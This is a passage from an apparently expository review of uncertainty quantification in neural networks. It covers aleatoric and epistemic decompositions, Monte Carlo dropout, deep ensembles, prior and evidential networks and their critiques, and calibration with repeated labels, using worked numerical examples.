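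In one test the noise varied with the input, and the 750 training points lay mostly in three clumps. The epistemic estimate was highest in the gaps between the clumps, where new data would help most, but the total uncertainty did not single out those gaps. Another test used a simulated agent that moves around a square and returns to one side whenever it crosses the opposite edge. Data were scarcest in one corner, but the epistemic estimate peaked in another, next to the edge where the agent's behaviour is harder to learn, so the estimate depended on more than the number of nearby examples.

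Depeweg and colleagues then used the program to select its own training data for 150 rounds. They scored the model by test log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what happens. Selecting by epistemic rather than total uncertainty raised the score from −1.92 to −1.79 on the clumped data and from 0.57 to 1.18 on the moving agent. It made almost no difference on a third problem, where the two measures rise and fall together (−2.06 against −2.04).

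These experiments used toy problems and small networks with two layers of 20 units. Even so, the split depended on the posterior approximation. The researchers' preferred setting of the algorithm gave results similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that is the gold standard, but two other settings did not.

The entropy version was still the most widely used decomposition in 2026, according to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026).

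### The variance formula

For regression, where the output is a number, researchers more often split the variance. Suppose network m predicts a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². Under that network's prediction, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the variance of the combined prediction:

total variance = average of σₘ² + (average of μₘ² − square of the average μₘ)

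The bracket is the variance of the networks' means, so the formula reads

total = average noise variance (aleatoric) + variance of the means (epistemic)

Suppose one network estimates that an object is 10 metres away, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and another estimates 14 metres, with a standard deviation of 3. The average noise variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The means each lie 2 metres from their average of 12, so their variance is 4. The total variance is 9, which gives a standard deviation of 3 metres. This is the same law of total variance used for the delivery times in the previous section, with uncertainty about which network is right in place of uncertainty about the weather.

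The variance and entropy formulas can give different epistemic shares for the same ensemble. The variance formula also works for a yes-or-no outcome, such as "cat" coded as 1 and "dog" as 0. If half the members give "cat" a probability of 0.88 and the other half give it 0.12, epistemic uncertainty is 58% of the total under the variance formula and 47% under the entropy formula. Describing a prediction's uncertainty as "mostly epistemic" is therefore not very informative without saying which measure was used.

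### How a network learns its own noise level

The variance formula needs a σ² for each input, and no dataset comes with labels for noise. Networks learn it from a change to the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. The network outputs both a prediction μ and a variance σ², and for each example it pays

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. Suppose the prediction is off by 3. The loss is 4.5 if the network outputs a variance of 1, 1.6 if it outputs 9, and 2.25 if it outputs 81. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so across many similar inputs the network learns to output the average squared error of its predictions for those inputs.

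Nix and Weigend proposed this approach in 1994, and it spread through deep learning after 2016. Kendall and Gal emphasized that it also makes training more robust to wrong labels, because the loss divides each squared error by σ², so examples with high predicted noise have less influence on the fit. For classification, their network adds random noise of a learned size to its raw class scores before converting them into probabilities.

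The loss contains no information about why an error occurred, so σ² includes errors of every kind. A model that can fit only straight lines will include its misfit to a noiseless curve in its noise estimate, which is how the engineer in the previous section got an aleatoric figure of 0.30. Conversely, a network that has memorized its training examples makes almost no errors on them, so it will learn a σ² that is too small for new examples.

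### Two substitutes for the posterior

Both formulas average over plausible networks, so they require a way to generate those networks. The method that takes the least computation is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran the same input through the network many times, and treated each pass as a sample from the posterior. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, works on any network already trained with dropout. Their variance estimate was the variance across passes plus a constant for the noise. Kendall and Gal later replaced the constant with the learned σ².

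Gal and Ghahramani justified the method by proving that training with dropout fits an approximation to the posterior of a related model, a deep Gaussian process. But the approximation comes from a narrow family, in which a random mask removes units at a rate the engineer usually sets in advance.

A one-weight model shows that dropout variance can persist however much data is available. Suppose y = x with no noise, the model predicts y = wx, and dropout sets w to zero on 20% of passes. Training with squared error gives w = 1 on the remaining passes, because the loss compares each pass with the target separately. At x = 1, the predictions are 1 on 80% of passes and 0 on the rest, a variance of 0.16. Infinite data would not reduce this variance, though an exact posterior would shrink to a point. Large networks can average much of it away, so the example does not show that dropout estimates in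 real networks are insensitive to the amount of data. In Valdenegro-Toro's comparison of methods on toy problems, however, Monte Carlo dropout gave about the same uncertainty for small and large training sets in regression, although its uncertainty fell with more data in classification.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, raised a related objection. They argued that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, so if the dropout rate isn't tuned to the data, dropout is more plausibly interpreted as averaging an ensemble of networks that share weights. They proposed training an ensemble of separate networks instead, five by default. Each network is trained on the whole dataset, and the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training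 examples.

They tested both methods by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters, which belong to none of the learned classes. As the number of networks grew, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes. Dropout still produced highly confident predictions for some letters. They also ranked images by how much the networks disagreed, measured as the sum of each member's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average prediction. Dividing this sum by the number of members gives the mutual information in the entropy formula, although they did not present it as a decomposition. Smith (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, also found failures in Monte Carlo dropout and recommended ensembles of probabilistic models to improve the estimates.

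Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian and did not claim to sample from a posterior. They thought this might be an advantage. Bayesian averaging assumes that one member of the model class is true and gradually shifts its weight to that member, whereas combining several networks can help when none of them is true.

Anyone who applies the entropy formula to such an ensemble and interprets the result as Bayesian epistemic uncertainty assumes that training from random starting points finds each kind of solution roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The ensemble's inventors did not make this assumption. Five networks are also a very small sample. If a minority prediction has 5% of the posterior weight, five independent draws will miss it 77% of the time, and ten will miss it 60% of the time. Wimmer and colleagues therefore warn that small ensembles systematically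 undersample unlikely predictions, which particularly affects the epistemic estimate.

### What Kendall and Gal measured

Kendall and Gal combined Monte Carlo dropout with a learned noise level. Besides the distance estimation described in the first section, they varied the amount of training data for segmentation on CamVid, a set of street scenes with 367 training images, 233 test images and 11 categories. Accuracy is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, and the epistemic figures are in thousandths.

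| Share of CamVid used for training | Accuracy (%) | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |

The epistemic figure fell at each step, by 31% overall. Kendall and Gal described the aleatoric figure as approximately constant. It ended close to where it began, but in between it rose by nearly half and fell back, a larger swing than any in the epistemic column. The table doesn't include repeated training runs, so readers can't tell whether this swing was due to chance.

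The sum of the two columns has no meaning, because one is an entropy of class probabilities and the other is a variance of the raw scores before conversion into probabilities. The experiment did not use the entropy formula, so its results concern a different quantity and do not show that mutual information falls with more data.

For distance estimation, the two variances do add, and if they are in the same units as the errors, their sum should match the average squared error of a well-calibrated network. With the full training set, the sum was about 3.3, while the root-mean-square error of 3.87 metres gives an average squared error of about 15. The predicted variance was between a fifth and a quarter of the average squared error for all three training set sizes. The comparison is rough, because the table gives no units for the variances and Kendall and Gal trained with absolute rather than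 squared errors. But it suggests that the two components could behave roughly as hoped while failing to account for most of the squared error.

Researchers came to assume, as Kendall and Gal had concluded, that more data can explain away only epistemic uncertainty and that only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal's own segmentation results fit the second assumption poorly, as noted in the first section, and later experiments tested both more directly.

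Kendall and Gal also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty matters more when data are plentiful. On CamVid, modelling aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy from 67.1% to 67.4%, modelling epistemic uncertainty raised it to 67.2%, and modelling both raised it to 67.5%. These differences are small, and the dataset has only a few hundred images. The 50 dropout passes used to estimate epistemic uncertainty could also make a network 50 times slower. They left a real-time version to future work.

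### What the formulas guarantee

The entropy and variance formulas are identities, so they hold for any set of predictions, however badly the networks were trained. The two parts add up to the total and neither is negative, provided that every term is computed from the same set of predictions. If the total instead comes from a single pass with dropout off, and the aleatoric part from passes with dropout on, the epistemic remainder can be negative. For example, if the single pass assigns 95% probability to one of two classes and the dropout passes have an average entropy of 0.47 bit, the remainder is 0.29 − 0.47, or −0.18 bit.

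Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute its interpretation. The identity relates quantities computed from a model's beliefs, but calling its terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" implies that they describe the world. Suppose every network in an ensemble assigns 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog" for a sharp photograph of a hairless cat, because none has learned to tell the breed from a dog. The formula returns 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. Yet the photograph is not ambiguous, since someone who knew the breed would have no doubt that it shows a cat.

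Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the confusion to Gal's work and to the paper by Kendall and Gal, which used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several quantities each. "Aleatoric" could mean the randomness in the process that generated the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training, or the average entropy that the formula computes. "Epistemic" could mean uncertainty about the weights, the total reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, or the mutual information. Some of these quantities coincide in special cases, but in general the computed ones are only estimates of the others, and they can be far off when data are scarce.

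The claim that data explain epistemic uncertainty away has some mathematical support, but less than its wording suggests. If a model updates exactly by Bayes' rule, another label for an input will, on average over the model's own predictions, reduce the mutual information that measures epistemic uncertainty there or leave it unchanged. A surprising label can correctly increase it. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that the chance of "cat" is 90%, and 1% to the hypothesis that it is 10%. Its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.02 bit. If the next label is "dog", the probability of the second hypothesis rises to about 8%, and the epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.18 bit.

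The identity gives no reason to trust either uncertainty estimate on unfamiliar inputs. The loss constrains σ² only where there are training examples, by comparing it with the errors on them. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and its aleatoric estimate may rise, fall or stay level depending on its architecture and weights. The same is true of the disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members, since training does not require them to differ on inputs unlike the training data.

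## Distributional uncertainty as a third component, and whether a network can learn it

Ordinary training does not teach a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed training for that uncertainty directly and argued that it should be its own category. They called it distributional uncertainty, which arises when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, and distinguished it from data uncertainty (their name for aleatoric uncertainty) and model uncertainty (uncertainty about the network's parameters).

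Malinin and Gales thought existing methods mixed up these three kinds of uncertainty. Some researchers had trained networks to predict nearly even class probabilities for unfamiliar inputs, which made those inputs look the same as ambiguous ones. Bayesian methods rely on plausible networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, but it is hard to choose a prior over millions of weights that produces this disagreement. Malinin and Gales wanted to estimate distributional uncertainty separately because it would call for a different response, such as collecting training data from the new distribution.

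### Adding a layer

A standard Bayesian classifier averages its predictions over the plausible settings of its parameters θ. Malinin and Gales inserted another layer. With μ for a full set of class probabilities, the prediction for an input x after training on data D is

P(class | x, D) = ∫∫ P(class | μ) · p(μ | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dμ dθ

The last factor is the posterior over parameters, and its spread is the model uncertainty. The middle factor is the distribution over class probabilities μ that a network with parameters θ outputs, instead of a single set of probabilities, and its spread is the distributional uncertainty. The first factor is the randomness that remains once μ is fixed.

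Suppose two networks trained on handwritten digits are given a letter. If both output widely spread distributions, both are signaling an unfamiliar input, and the uncertainty is distributional. If one confidently classifies the letter as a 3 and the other as an 8, the uncertainty is about the parameters. In practice, Malinin and Gales did not compute this uncertainty about parameters. They trained one network, which they called a prior network, and treated its parameters as known.

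A prior network outputs a positive number α for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. With two classes, this is the same kind of curve that described beliefs about the bent coin. After eight heads and two tails, α = (9, 3), which is each count plus one. The predicted probability of a class is its share of the total, here 9/12 for heads, and a larger total means a more concentrated belief. An output of (50, 50) for a photograph therefore represents as much certainty about its class probabilities as 98 tosses would give about the bias of a coin.

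Malinin and Gales wanted three kinds of output. On a diagram of all possible class probabilities, certain predictions lie at the corners and the even prediction lies at the centre. The belief should be sharp at a corner for a clear input, sharp at the centre for a familiar but ambiguous one, and flat for an unfamiliar one. Applying the entropy formula to two-class examples gives these figures in bits:

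| Belief | α for "cat" and "dog" | Prediction for "cat" | Total | Aleatoric | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp at a corner | 99, 1 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Sharp at the centre | 50, 50 | 50% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Flat | 1, 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The last two rows have the same prediction and the same total uncertainty, so only the spread of the belief distinguishes the blurred photograph from the strange one. Malinin and Gales measured this spread by mutual information and also by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which is highest when the belief is flat.

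### Learning from examples of the unfamiliar

The network learns these shapes from two sets of examples. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a sharp Dirichlet at the correct class's corner for ordinary training examples, and from a flat Dirichlet for out-of-distribution examples. The engineer chooses in advance how sharp the first target is. Malinin and Gales set its total α to 1,000 for handwritten digits and to 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

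Nobody can supply a representative sample of everything outside the training data. For the digits, Malinin and Gales instead generated artificial images near the edge of the training distribution, and for CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs of other objects. They then tested whether the CIFAR-10 network could recognize images from three further datasets as unfamiliar. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that a random unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50.

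| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | Prior network, entropy | Prior network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 90.8 | 83.7 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Scenes | 91.4 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Other objects | 88.7 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

The prior network did best throughout, although its classification error was slightly higher (8.5% against 8.0%). But it had trained on CIFAR-100 images as examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the other two methods had not. The plain entropy of its predictions worked almost as well as the new measure, which suggests that most of the gain came from the extra images rather than the extra layer.

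Malinin and Gales thought the layer made little difference because these datasets contain few ambiguous images. They therefore added heavy noise to the digits and tested whether networks could still tell them from letters. The ordinary network's entropy now scored only 58.4, while the prior network's differential entropy scored 99.8. The prior network's mutual information scored 22.3, far worse than guessing, because by that measure the network was usually more uncertain about the familiar digits than about the letters.

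The loss probably caused this reversal. Suppose noise makes an image equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. The intended belief is sharp and halfway between the corners for 3 and 8, but half of the labels pull it towards one corner and half towards the other. As Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, the network is then fitting a mixture of spikes at the corners. The single Dirichlet that best fits this mixture concentrates its weight near both corners, as if the image were certainly a 3 or certainly an 8. That belief has more mutual information than a flat one. Malinin and Gales's follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), swapped the two distributions in the divergence, which makes the target a single peak between the corners.

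### A new kind or a part of epistemic uncertainty?

Malinin and Gales acknowledged that the Bayesian framework already counts distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty. The best reason for separating it is that more of the same data may not reduce it. In Kendall and Gal's experiments, a network trained on four times as many street scenes was no less uncertain about indoor pictures. If epistemic uncertainty means whatever shrinks as the training set grows, this uncertainty doesn't count as epistemic and needs a separate term.

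But labelled pictures of rooms would reduce this uncertainty, so it is epistemic in the usual sense. Malinin and Gales implicitly assume this when they advise collecting data from the new distribution. In their 2019 follow-up, they gave "epistemic" and "distributional" as alternative names for what they now called knowledge uncertainty. Shen and colleagues call distributional uncertainty a kind of epistemic uncertainty, and *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, lists prior networks among the ways to represent epistemic uncertainty.

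The category is also less clear-cut than its name suggests. An input can differ from the training data without being hard to classify. For example, a network trained only on photos of dogs on grass may still easily recognize a dog in snow. The relation between inputs and labels can also change while the inputs look the same. If a hospital changes its rules on which fractures need a cast, the X-rays will look as familiar as before, so nothing in them will lower a prior network's confidence. The network can at best detect unfamiliar inputs, but training and test distributions can differ in other ways too.

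Distributional uncertainty therefore makes more sense as the part of epistemic uncertainty that has a particular cause. It is narrower than what some safety engineers call ontological uncertainty, which covers things that nobody thought to include in the model. The label still helps an engineer decide what data to collect, if the engineer can trust the network's estimate of distributional uncertainty.

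### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) tried to get the same kind of output without out-of-distribution examples, in a method they called evidential deep learning. Their network also outputs a Dirichlet, whose α values they interpret as the evidence for each class. The loss is the squared distance between the class probabilities and the correct label, averaged over the Dirichlet, plus λ times a penalty for departing from a flat Dirichlet, where λ is a constant the engineer chooses. They hoped the network would depart from the flat Dirichlet only where the data justified confidence.

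Amini and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to regression. Their network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and noise variances. Both methods became popular because they need only one network and one pass per input, and "evidential deep learning" became the name for a family of methods that now includes prior networks.

If the α values come straight from the network's output layer, they can take any value far from the training data. Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, address this by estimating how densely the training examples of each class cover the region around an input and using this density to set the evidence. In tests by Shen and colleagues, neither this technique nor training on out-of-distribution examples gave a clear advantage on real data, and the density models could perform poorly even with a moderate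 number of dimensions.

### Why certainty wins

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) raises a more basic objection. It shows that averaging an ordinary loss over a belief favours complete certainty, however little data the learner has.

A coin is enough to show why. Write y = 1 for heads and y = 0 for tails, and let the learner hold a belief Q about the probability p of heads. Its loss on a toss is the average of (y − p)² over Q, which works out as

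(y − mean of Q)² + variance of Q

The variance is never negative, so the learner can always lower its loss by moving the whole belief to its mean. After eight heads in ten tosses, the honest belief is again the Dirichlet (9, 3), with mean 0.75 and variance 0.014. Its average loss on those tosses is 0.177. A belief concentrated entirely on 0.75 has a loss of 0.163, and one concentrated on 0.8 has the lowest loss, 0.160. After a single toss that lands heads, the honest belief has a loss of 0.167, while complete certainty that the coin always lands heads has the lowest loss, zero.

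The variance adds the same amount to the loss however the coin lands, so unlike ordinary overfitting, this problem would remain if the learner were scored on fresh tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove the result for any convex loss, including squared error and the usual logarithmic loss.

Amini's regression loss has a different problem. It averages the predictions over the belief before scoring them, so it cannot distinguish beliefs with the same average prediction. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that many such beliefs exist. For example, one setting of the four outputs gives an aleatoric variance of 1.8 and an epistemic variance of 0.2, while another gives 0.4 and 1.6. Both produce the same predictive distribution, so no number of observations can favour either one. Only the penalty distinguishes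 them, and it favours the setting with the lower evidence value, whatever the true split.

### How the penalty fixes the answer

The penalty for moving away from a flat belief is supposed to prevent false certainty. It resembles a Bayesian prior, but a prior counts only once, however many observations are weighed against it. Evidential learning adds a penalty for every training example, so the total penalty grows as fast as the evidence.

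Shen and colleagues worked out what this implies. For the logarithmic loss with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best output for class k is

αₖ = 1 + pₖ / λ

where pₖ is the true probability of the class. The amount of data does not appear in the formula. A Bayesian who started from a flat belief would arrive at this belief after about 1/λ observations of the input. The network therefore reports the doubt of someone who has tossed the coin 1/λ times, even if it has seen a million tosses. For a fair coin, the entropy formula then gives:

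| λ | α for heads and tails | Equivalent number of tosses | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0.80 bit | 0.20 bit |
| 0.1 | 6, 6 | 10 | 0.94 bit | 0.06 bit |
| 0.01 | 51, 51 | 100 | 0.99 bit | 0.01 bit |

With unlimited data, the aleatoric figure should be 1 bit and the epistemic figure zero, but both depend on the engineer's choice of λ. The revised prior networks have the same problem on familiar inputs, because the engineer chooses how sharp the target is, and that sharpness plays the role of 1/λ. Sensoy's squared loss also pulls the network towards a fixed target, although that target has no simple formula.

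Bengs and colleagues had earlier argued that a large λ prevents the belief from ever settling on the truth and that a small λ still produces false certainty. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly treated the differential entropy of a completely certain belief as zero, when it is minus infinity. After this correction, the claim about small λ fails, but the claim about large λ holds for every positive λ.

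The simulation by Bengs and colleagues also seems to conflict with this theory. With λ at 0.5, the entropy of the learned belief about a fair coin fell from 9.2 to 2.7 bits as the number of tosses rose from 10 to 100,000. But the results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. A hundred tosses with λ at 1 gave 8.189 bits, and a thousand with λ at 10 gave 8.190. One would expect this pattern if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, as in Bayesian updating, rather than once per toss.

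Bengs and colleagues mention that an engineer could imitate Bayesian updating by lowering λ as the dataset grows, but they object that someone outside the learner would still be controlling its uncertainty. A single λ also can't suit every input. A network trained on thousands of ordinary cats and two hairless ones should output much more evidence when shown an ordinary cat than when shown a hairless one.

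### Could a better loss work?

Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic loss, give forecasters an incentive to report probabilities honestly. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% minimizes their expected loss only by reporting 70%. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) examines whether any loss gives forecasters the same incentive to report their uncertainty about the probability itself.

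Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that it is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. Each reports a belief about the coin's probability of heads, and the loss depends only on that report and the result of one toss. Both forecasters expect heads with probability 50%, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Any report that is best for one is therefore also best for the other, although their honest reports would be very different. A loss can avoid punishing honesty by scoring only the average prediction, but then it gives no reason to report one spread instead of another.

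Bengs and colleagues prove non-existence results for classification and regression, under conditions they admit are not quite exhaustive, and show that these results cover Amini's loss. They attribute the difficulty to what a learner can observe. It can learn about probabilities from single outcomes, but to learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need to observe probabilities, and each input has only one true set of them. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty seems to require a Bayesian prior.

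Shen and colleagues reply that the theorems concern only losses that compare a belief with an outcome. If an engineer can construct a reasonable target belief by other means, they argue, a network can still learn to match that target directly.

### What trained networks did

Jürgens and colleagues proposed such a target, which they call a reference distribution. It is the distribution of predictions at an input from many ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh dataset of the same size. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training data. They argue that an evidential network of the same design should come close to this distribution. They don't present it as the one true epistemic uncertainty, since it varies with the network design and the training method.

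They tested this on an artificial problem with a single input, where the true probability of one class ranged from 50% to 90%. For each of three dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000 examples, they drew 100 datasets to estimate the reference distribution. An evidential network that averaged the loss over its belief without a penalty became almost completely certain. Adding a penalty increased its uncertainty, but no value of λ from 0 to 0.5 brought the result close to the reference. The difference was especially large where there were no training data. For losses like Amini's, which score the average prediction, repeated training runs on the same data gave very different amounts of evidence.

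Results on real data were similar. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on datasets of increasing size, test accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although the randomness in the data stayed the same.

A network with these failures can still detect unfamiliar images well, because detection requires only that they rank above familiar ones in uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the strong results reported for evidential methods. Shen and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images better as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. The smallest value corresponds to a target of about 10,000 imaginary observations for every familiar input, regardless of how much the network has learned about it. Tuning λ for detection may therefore improve the ranking while making the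 uncertainty estimates less meaningful.

Shen and colleagues attribute the faults described above to prior networks' use of a single setting of the parameters, which can't show how much the prediction depends on the data. They instead train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. This method performed close to the best of those they compared at detecting unfamiliar images and the network's own mistakes, and its epistemic estimate no longer had those faults. Training takes more computation, and the method still depends on the original networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs.

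Later defenders mostly accept the criticism and make a smaller claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on learning what users find relevant from their clicks, treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic, not an exact measure. Its training method rewards spread-out beliefs and stops early, before the belief can collapse to a point. This may work well in practice, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on when training stops. Jürgens and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the claimed evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

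Others have looked for replacements. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives its loss from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing ignorance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that evidential learning is unsuitable for quantifying epistemic uncertainty. It also argues that researchers have few principled ways to check whether a second-order estimate is right, and proposes a test.

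### Asking for a second label

One way to check is to collect more than one label for the same input. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) developed the two-label version, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) extended it to any number of labels.

Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. For a large group of scans, it gives a probability of 50%. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. If one doctor labels each scan, half of the labels will be "yes" in either case. If a second doctor labels them independently, the two doctors will disagree on half of the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

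The same method measures cases in between. If p is the probability that a doctor says "yes" to a given scan, the share of scans to which both doctors say "yes" is the average of p². As with the two redundant channels, this exceeds the square of the average p by the variance of p. If half of the scans have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.2, both doctors will say "yes" to 34% of them, and subtracting 0.5² leaves a variance of 0.09. This variance is the uncertainty that a better model could remove by telling the scans apart. The title *Experts Don't Cheat* refers to a related test. An expert who knows a scan's true probability gains nothing from seeing the first doctor's answer before predicting the second, but a model that can't tell the scans apart benefits from seeing it.

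Ahdritz and colleagues turn this into a general standard. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all the inputs for which it reports the same belief about the class probabilities, that belief matches the distribution of the true probabilities. They prove that the model's aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in that group of inputs, and that its epistemic estimate equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the group's average.

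The guarantee requires no assumption about the process that produced the data. A Bayesian model's split has a similar guarantee only if the model class contains the true distribution and the posterior is calculated accurately, conditions that engineers can rarely verify. Engineers can also apply the standard to an existing ensemble, or use repeated labels to correct a trained classifier's split.

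Full higher-order calibration would take unlimited labels per input. With k labels per input, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough to measure uncertainty by squared error, as in the X-ray calculation, but other measures may need more. The number of examples that the correction method needs grows with the number of classes raised to the power k, so going from two labels to four in a ten-class problem multiplies that factor by a hundred.

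The guarantee applies to groups, not to single inputs. A group with an average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.5 bit may contain both clear scans and very ambiguous ones. The epistemic figure also does not show how to improve the model, since the remedy might be more data, a different network or longer training.

The labels must also be independent draws from the true distribution for that input. Two doctors who trained together may share a mistake, and the method will then count their agreement as evidence that the scan is clear. In Gruber and colleagues' job-coding example, the estimated split would have depended on whether the annotators came from the same institute.

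Such labels are sometimes available. Several people can label the same image, and a large model teaching a smaller one can answer the same question many times. But most training sets have one label per input, and a second label is impossible for many important outcomes. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a health outcome happens only once per patient. Two doctors can give independent opinions on whether a fracture needs a cast, but nobody can observe twice whether that patient's bone heals without one. Repeated opinions therefore help calibrate predictions of what doctors will say, which may differ from what will happen to the patient.

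Even perfect labels calibrate the model only for the population of inputs they came from. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the groups may contain a different mix of cases, and the calibration guarantee no longer applies until doctors label a new sample. Repeated labels can therefore separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs, but they can't validate the distributional uncertainty that prior networks were meant to capture.

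## Whether entropy and mutual information measure the right things

Repeated labels can show whether a reported split is accurate for a group of inputs, but not whether entropy and mutual information are the right quantities to report. To address that second question, Wimmer and colleagues in 2022 took a belief about the class probabilities as given, listed the properties any sensible measure of its uncertainty should have, and checked the standard measures against the list.

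Beliefs about a coin of unknown bias are enough to state their requirements.

| Requirement | Do the standard measures meet it? |
|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero if only one bias is possible | Yes |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest when every bias is equally plausible | Total does, epistemic does not |
| Spreading a belief out around the same average raises total and epistemic uncertainty | Epistemic rises, total stays the same |
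| Moving a belief towards 50%, with its shape unchanged, raises total and aleatoric uncertainty | Total rises, and so does aleatoric except for some lopsided beliefs |
| Moving a belief, with its shape unchanged, leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | No |

The uniform belief, in which every bias is equally plausible, is the usual Bayesian way to represent complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues therefore expected a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be highest for this belief. Instead, the entropy formula gives 0.72 bit of aleatoric and 0.28 bit of epistemic uncertainty, the same figures as for the flat belief in the previous section.

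For a coin flip, the highest epistemic score, 1 bit, goes to a belief split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails". Wimmer and colleagues object that someone who holds this belief knows a great deal, since they have ruled out every bias but two and know that the outcome does not depend on chance. Total uncertainty depends only on the average prediction, so it is 1 bit for any belief that gives heads and tails equal probability on average.

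They also compare two beliefs of equal width, one uniform between 30% and 70% and the other between 45% and 85%, and report epistemic uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.08 bit. The second figure appears to be an error, because the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bit. The corrected values still violate the requirement, and the difference is larger if the second belief is moved to between 60% and 100%, where epistemic uncertainty is 0.068 bit.

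Wimmer and colleagues make a more serious mistake about spreading when they say that mutual information can break this requirement. The requirement applies only when the average stays the same, and in their example the average bias changes from 70% to 50%. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), which Wimmer co-authored, proved that mutual information always rises when a belief spreads out around the same average.

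### The case for disagreement

Not everyone accepts that the uniform belief should score highest. Andreas Kirsch, Lisa Wimmer and David Holzmüller discussed this on Twitter in 2024. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the discussion as between a "disagreement" side and an "axiomatic" side, and list Kirsch's work under disagreement.

The disagreement view makes sense if the aim is to predict the next toss. Mutual information is how much learning the coin's true bias would reduce uncertainty about that toss. With the two-point belief, learning the bias would turn even odds into certainty, a reduction of one bit. With the uniform belief, the reduction would average only 0.28 bit, because most of the possible biases leave the outcome uncertain.

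The axiomatic view makes more sense if the aim is to learn the bias itself. The table shows how much information a Bayesian should expect to gain about each coin's bias by tossing it.

| Number of tosses | Two-point belief | Uniform belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.28 bit |
| 10 | 1 bit | 1.23 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 2.74 bits |

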